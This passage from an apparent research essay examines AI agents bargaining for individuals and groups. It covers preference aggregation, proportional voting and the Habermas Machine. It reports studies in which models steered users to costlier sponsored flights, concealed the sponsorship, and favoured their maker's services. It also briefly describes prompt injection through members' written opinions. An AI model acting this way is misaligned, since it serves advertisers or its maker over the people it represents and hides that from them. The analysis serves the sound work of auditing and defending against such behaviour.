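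Liu's definition is the closest to fiduciary law because it covers authority and consent as well as keeping secrets. Only Greenwood tests whether a commission influences the agent, a long-standing worry about representatives, and in just three scenarios. None of the four studies tests an agent whose underlying model comes from the company it is negotiating with.

### Agents that favour a sponsor

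The company that makes an AI agent's model can compromise the agent's loyalty to the person it represents. Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). A shopping agent built on either company's model could end up serving the advertisers.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They told the models that the company earned commission from certain airlines and would like, but did not require, the assistant to favour those airlines. The models then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

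Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Models also recommended it more often to customers who seemed rich (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend it, but in a disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

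This experiment shows what models do when a company nudges them, but it isn't evidence that companies are doing so. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, official documents described clearly labelled advertisements, which ChatGPT places below its answers. Labelled advertisements are much less worrying than biased recommendations, but biased recommendations would probably sell more. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot led far more people to choose sponsored e-books than a search page did.

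Users can resist the nudge by adding a short instruction to their request. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tried instructions that a user without technical knowledge could type. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open models and eliminated them in OpenAI's. Most people won't know to do this, but a group's software could add the instruction to every member's request.

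### Agents that favour their maker

AI models may favour companies they are linked to without being told to. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked models to write software that needed an outside service, such as data storage, which several companies could supply. They compared ten models linked to those companies with three independent ones, to account for differences in the services' popularity.

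Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the independent models did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it grew to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents on a larger project. If Gemini picked Google for the first file, Google services also made up about 90% of its choices in later files that didn't need to match. The user pays for the wrong service whatever the cause, but Catal and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence of intent, since the cause could be as innocent as training on the company's own documentation.

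Smaller tests give mixed results:

- Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found that models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark scores justified. That is like moving up one place in every fifth ranking.
- *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, after showing them a post that tagged an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3% higher when the company was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower probability when the company was Google.
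- *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated good words with the company behind whatever identity the researchers assigned them, even a fictional one.

The last result suggests that some of the bias comes from what a model is told about itself, and tests of coding agents provide better evidence of this. According to *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software tools more than 80% of the time when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but only 22% of the time without it. When a prompt described OpenAI's tools as better, the figures were 88% with Claude Code and 16% without it.

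The product gives the model extra instructions, including a description of when to use Anthropic's tools. The description does not tell Claude to prefer them, but Claude cited it in its written reasoning as grounds for doing so. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's tools almost every time by default, though it usually switched when told that Anthropic's were better. Neither agent rated code higher just because its own company's model had supposedly written it.

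Favouritism is common when models choose tools, but it varies a lot with the task. Choosing a tool is also different from bargaining, so it is unclear whether a Claude agent would negotiate less firmly with Anthropic over a refund than with an internet provider. A group that negotiates with an AI developer should avoid this risk by using another company's model for those talks, or an open-weight model that it runs itself.

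### What an auditor can and cannot see

AI representatives are easier to audit than human ones in some important ways. An agent can log every message it sends, whereas a human negotiator might reveal a client's limit in an unrecorded conversation. Liu's program found disclosed passport numbers and unauthorised deals in such logs without needing a judge's opinion. The agent also has no personal debts and earns no commission, although the company that supplies it might earn one.

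Rerunning negotiations also helps auditors catch rare failures. If an agent reveals its client's limit in one negotiation out of 100, an auditor who runs 300 simulated negotiations has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI services, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a question. They also recommend testing the product that consumers use. The Claude Code results show why, since an auditor who tested only the bare model would have missed most of the bias.

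But those 300 negotiations will reveal only the flaws that the scenarios trigger. If an agent is disloyal only when it negotiates against its own maker, tests against imaginary landlords will never reveal this. An auditor could run each negotiation twice, changing only the opponent's name from the maker to a rival. A consistent price gap would be good evidence of favouritism, even if nobody could explain what caused it.

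The log also doesn't show why an agent acted as it did, because it records the agent's actions and not the preferences it learned in training. Greenwood lists training incentives among the things the Stanford tests can't detect. An agent's written reasoning sometimes helps, as it did with Claude Code, but it may be incomplete. Human motives are hidden too, so this is only partly a disadvantage of AI. But an employer doesn't shape a human negotiator's mind the way an AI developer shapes its model, and the developer may also be the counterparty.

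A shared model also spreads the damage from a single flaw. If 100 human negotiators each serve 100 members and one of them takes bribes, 100 members suffer. If one model serves all 10,000 members and favours a sponsor at a cost to them of $5 per purchase, the group loses $50,000 when each member buys once, and no member loses enough to investigate. But once someone finds the flaw in pooled records, one correction protects every member, whereas replacing one dishonest human negotiator does not correct any of the other 99.

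Repairs don't always last, because a company can change the model or its instructions overnight. An agent that passed the tests may behave differently after such a change. The group would need a contract that requires the company to give notice of each change, and it would have to rerun the tests every time.

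## One AI speaking for a group whose members disagree

A loyal agent can still lack a clear position to negotiate for. An agent with one client can ask her what she wants, but one that negotiates a single contract for 100 people has to combine their differing wishes into one position. The agents in Project Deal and the AI AGENT Act avoid this task because each serves one user.

An AI could represent a group whose members disagree in five steps. It would ask members what they want, preferably in an interview. It would then estimate their views on options it had not asked about, because new proposals come up during negotiations. It would combine the answers into a list of demands, get the members' approval, and report back on what it won and gave up. Unions already do most of this with surveys, meetings and ratification votes, but no union can interview 100,000 people at length. An AI can,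 so it could improve the first two steps a lot. Combining the answers is harder, because every method favours some members over others.

### Combining the answers

Suppose 100 members are choosing five demands to put to an AI developer. Sixty of them would approve any of five demands about price. Another 20 want limits on the use of their conversations, and the last 20 want longer notice before the developer withdraws a model. Under majority rule, the five most popular demands win. All five are about price, so the other 40 members get none of the demands they wanted.

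The group could instead choose the demands with the highest total benefit. If each price demand is worth $2 to each of the 60, it is worth $120 in total. A data limit worth $30 to each of 20 members is worth $600, so it ranks first. The same reasoning favoured Offer B over Offer A, and it has the same bias towards members who can afford to pay. It also relies on members to report honestly what a demand is worth to them.

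Proportional representation gives each part of the group a share of the list that reflects its size. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard for this. With n members and k places on the list, justified representation requires that in any group of at least n/k members who all approve of the same option, at least one member approves of something on the final list. Here n/k is 100/5, or 20. The 20 members who want a data limit are therefore just enough to qualify, and a list with only price demands fails the test.

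The standard is low. If one member of each group of 20 also likes price cuts, the all-price list passes, although the other 38 still get nothing. The standard also doesn't guarantee the 60 more than one demand. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out stronger versions, which entitle a group three times the minimum size to three places if its members agree on at least three options.

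Aziz and colleagues showed that proportional approval voting always meets both the basic standard and a stronger one. Each member gives a list of demands one point for the first demand on it that she approves of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins.

| List | Points from the 60 | Points from the other 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five price demands | 137 | 0 | 137 |
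| Four price demands and the data limit | 125 | 20 | 145 |
| Three price demands, the data limit and longer notice | 110 | 40 | 150 |

The winning list gives the 60 three demands and each group of 20 one demand, in proportion to their numbers.

### When there is only one contract

A list of demands is only an opening position, and the developer may reply with one take-it-or-leave-it contract. The members are then choosing a single option, so k is 1 and n/k is 100. Only all 100 members agreeing would be entitled to anything, so the 20 lose the protection they had when the group drew up its list.

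The representative could treat each clause of the contract as a separate place, but the developer decides which clauses to accept and might grant the three price demands while refusing the other two. The representative could refuse to sign without the data limit, but then 60 members would risk losing their price cuts for the sake of 20.

Where possible, negotiating a choice of contracts would be better than negotiating a single contract. The developer could offer one plan with a lower price and another with a data limit, and each member could pick. This doesn't work for terms that have to be the same for everyone, such as how long the developer keeps an old model running.

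### The Habermas Machine

The best-known early experiment on combining opinions with AI is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure was as follows:

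1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. Members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, members ranked those too, and finally they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

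To compare the system with people, the researchers appointed one person in each of 75 six-person groups as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The AI's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

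The members' criticisms improved the result. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions within groups also moved closer together, which did not happen when people merely read and rated one another's opinions.

The system treated minorities fairly well. They made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But members' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

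*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two criticisms. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández objects that anyone who chooses what to optimise and how to combine opinions has already taken a view of what deliberation should achieve. A bargaining group needs a common position whether or not its members agree, so Volpe's objection matters less there. Palomo Hernández's objection matters more, because the method of combining opinions in a negotiation affects who gets the money.

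### Generative social choice

A single statement can hide disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces several statements, each representing an equal share of the members. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. An AI model looks for the statement that would get the highest rating from the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters. The method assigns that statement to those 20 people, then repeats the process with the other 80.

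Fish and colleagues proved that this method satisfies a version of justified representation. If 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least five points, at least one of them must also give five or more to the statement the method assigned to her. The same holds for any other score. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just the options on a ballot as in an ordinary vote.

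But the proof assumes the AI model predicts every person's rating perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests with GPT-4o, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The method still worked well in a trial on abortion policy. Fish and colleagues drew five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to another 100. Of the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

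In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limited the total length of the statements and gave each group control over a share of it. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the space, because an equal split would mislead readers about the balance of opinion.

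A negotiator could divide concessions in the same way. If the developer will probably give up about $100,000 in total, the 20 members who want a data limit could direct $20,000 of it. A limit that costs the developer $30,000 would need the support of ten more members. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how large the budget is until the bargaining is over.

The five statements can contradict one another, so they can't simply be used as the clauses of a contract. The method is therefore most useful early on, when the representative needs to know which groups exist and how large they are.

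### How well AI predicts what members want

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained six older models on choices that Brazilians made between policy proposals in 2022. The models then predicted other people's choices from facts such as their age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time. All six predicted the choices of liberals and graduates more accurately than other people's.

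The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. A representative could therefore learn a good deal about a large group from a few interviews.

A model that predicts some members' preferences more accurately than others' can still produce the wrong result. Suppose 55 members prefer longer notice and 45 prefer a lower price, and the model predicts correctly for 65% of the first group and 80% of the second. It would count about 36 of the 55 as supporters of longer notice, plus nine of the 45 by mistake, so the lower price would appear to win by 55 to 45.

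More personal information may reduce the problem. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI representatives for shareholders, cites evidence that models predict individuals more accurately and with less bias when they have more personal context. Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, suggest judging a representative by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would if the person had taken part. That is a sensible test for a bargaining group, because a wrong prediction can reverse the outcome or have no effect on it.

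Models can also neglect minorities when they summarise what people have actually written. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on thousands of opinions. On a question about tariffs, the summaries were worse at representing people who thought they were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was small but at least ten times larger than the gap between randomly chosen groups. The scores came from a specially trained model that agreed only moderately with human raters, though more than off-the-shelf models did.

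The Habermas Machine did not neglect minorities in this way, probably because it simulated an election and let members object to the result. A group would therefore be unwise to paste its members' opinions into a chatbot and treat the summary as its bargaining position.

### Approval and reporting back

Members can correct a representative's mistakes only if they look at what it did. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users, join discussions on their behalf, and write and rank statements. Users receive a weekly email about something their agent did and can change its opinions at any time. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but a representative shouldn't take a lack of corrections as approval.

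The opinions that agents wrote from memory probably needed correcting, because they resembled one another more than those written after agents had interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, so the evidence is weak, but it is still a good reason to interview members again before each negotiation.

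Their experiments also showed a conflict between statements that represent everyone and statements that someone could act on. This would be a serious problem in a negotiation. All 100 members might endorse "the developer should respect our privacy", but that statement would commit the developer to almost nothing. "The developer must delete conversations after 30 days" is a real demand, but some members would rather keep their history.

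Members' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the process was fair. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred having one. Many praised the facilitators for including everyone, although members' shares of the conversation became no more equal. The facilitators also influenced where the money went. With one type, the average share for a women's charity was 5.5 percentage points lower than with no facilitator.

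Speaking up for a minority can also have drawbacks for its members. In an experiment with 96 people, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that when an AI relayed minority members' messages, those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. A representative should probably ask dissenting members before it passes on their views, even if it does so anonymously.

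### Bargaining against an opponent

All these systems help people agree among themselves, and none faces an opponent who gains when the group does badly. No published experiment appears to have tested one AI bargaining against an opponent on behalf of a group whose members disagree. The tests of agents' loyalty included opponents, but each agent had only one client.

The closest experiment is probably *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models that each served several simulated users at once. In one task, the users gave conflicting instructions and the model had to follow the person with more authority. In another, it could share confidential information only with authorised users. In a third, it had to find a meeting time for users who were free at different times and did not always give their availability at first.

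Most models did worse when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. Models also kept secrets less reliably in longer conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. Even the best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, failed to arrange a valid meeting in about a fifth of cases, and larger groups were harder to schedule.

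A group's negotiator would need these skills to remember many people's wishes and keep their secrets. But Yang and colleagues gave the models fixed rules for settling conflicts, so the models did not have to decide how much each person's wishes should count. A negotiator for 100 equal members could not settle conflicts by deferring to a chief executive.

Having an opponent also makes it harder for the representative to report back to members. If the developer learns that 60 of the 100 members would sign for a $2 discount, it can offer that and ignore the other 40. The representative therefore has to hide the group's minimum terms from the developer, which probably means hiding them from most members too. An independent auditor could record the minimum before the talks and publish it afterwards, so members could check whether their representative had kept to it.

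A proper experiment would give each member private preferences and the opponent a secret limit. Researchers would then know which deals were possible and could compare the AI's deal with an elected human negotiator's. They should also measure how the gains were divided, because the average could be high even if a minority got nothing.

### Members who misstate their wishes

A member may exaggerate to get her way. If the group adds up dollar values, each of the 60 could claim that a price demand is worth $50 to her instead of $2, which would raise its apparent total from $120 to $3,000, far above the $600 for the data limit. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn of this weakness in methods that add up the strength of people's preferences. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so a member can put a demand first but can't give it extra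 weight by exaggerating how much she values it.

Rankings and approvals don't remove the incentive to lie. Under proportional approval voting, a member who wants both lower prices and longer notice might hide her support for the price demands, because they will win anyway. Longer notice would then gain a full point from her instead of a quarter. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that always picks a single winner and doesn't let one voter dictate the result will sometimes reward a voter for lying.

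The group can at least limit the damage from exaggeration, for example by giving every member 100 points to divide among the possible demands. Anyone who exaggerates one wish then has fewer points for the others.

### Fake members

A developer could also enrol fake members in the group. In a 60 to 40 vote, 21 fakes on the losing side would reverse the result. If the group chooses five demands proportionally, 25 fakes added to 100 real members would make up a fifth of the group, so they could claim one demand. Even one fake member might learn the group's plans.

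AI lets one person run hundreds of fake members, each of whom gives a different and plausible interview. The fake members may also influence the real ones. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents, just by taking part as ordinary members, changed the conventions that human groups settled on. An outsider might not be able to tell such a consensus from one that people had reached alone.

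Requiring a paid account with the developer would not help much, since the developer can create accounts for itself at almost no cost. The group would have to check that each member is a real and separate person, which takes work and may put off people who value their privacy.

A real member could also hide an instruction to the AI in her written opinion, such as to treat her demand as the group's first priority. Gudiño-Rosero tested how the success of such attacks on AI-written consensus statements varied with the balance of opinion in the group. A separate program should therefore screen members' opinions before the negotiating model reads them.

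### An operator who frames the question

The organisation that runs the AI can influence the result through the options it offers, without inventing votes. Suppose it lets each member choose only one demand and divides the data limit into three options: no training, no advertising and deletion after 30 days. The limit's 20 supporters might split seven, seven and six, so none of the three gets the 20 votes it needs for a place on the list. The Habermas Machine's voting rule prevents similar options from splitting the vote in this way, but it can't restore an option that the organisation left out.

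The operator can also influence how members hear each other's views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which an AI rewrites the opinions people exchange, and shows how the AI's bias affects where the group's opinion settles. An operator that earns a commission on cash payments would have a reason to make the data limit sound unpopular.

Members can protect themselves by having the operator publish its questions and its method of combining answers before the interviews begin, and by adding their own demands. An auditor could then re-interview a random sample of members, using different wording and another company's model. If 20 members support the data limit under one wording and six under the other, the group should settle the wording before sending the developer anything.
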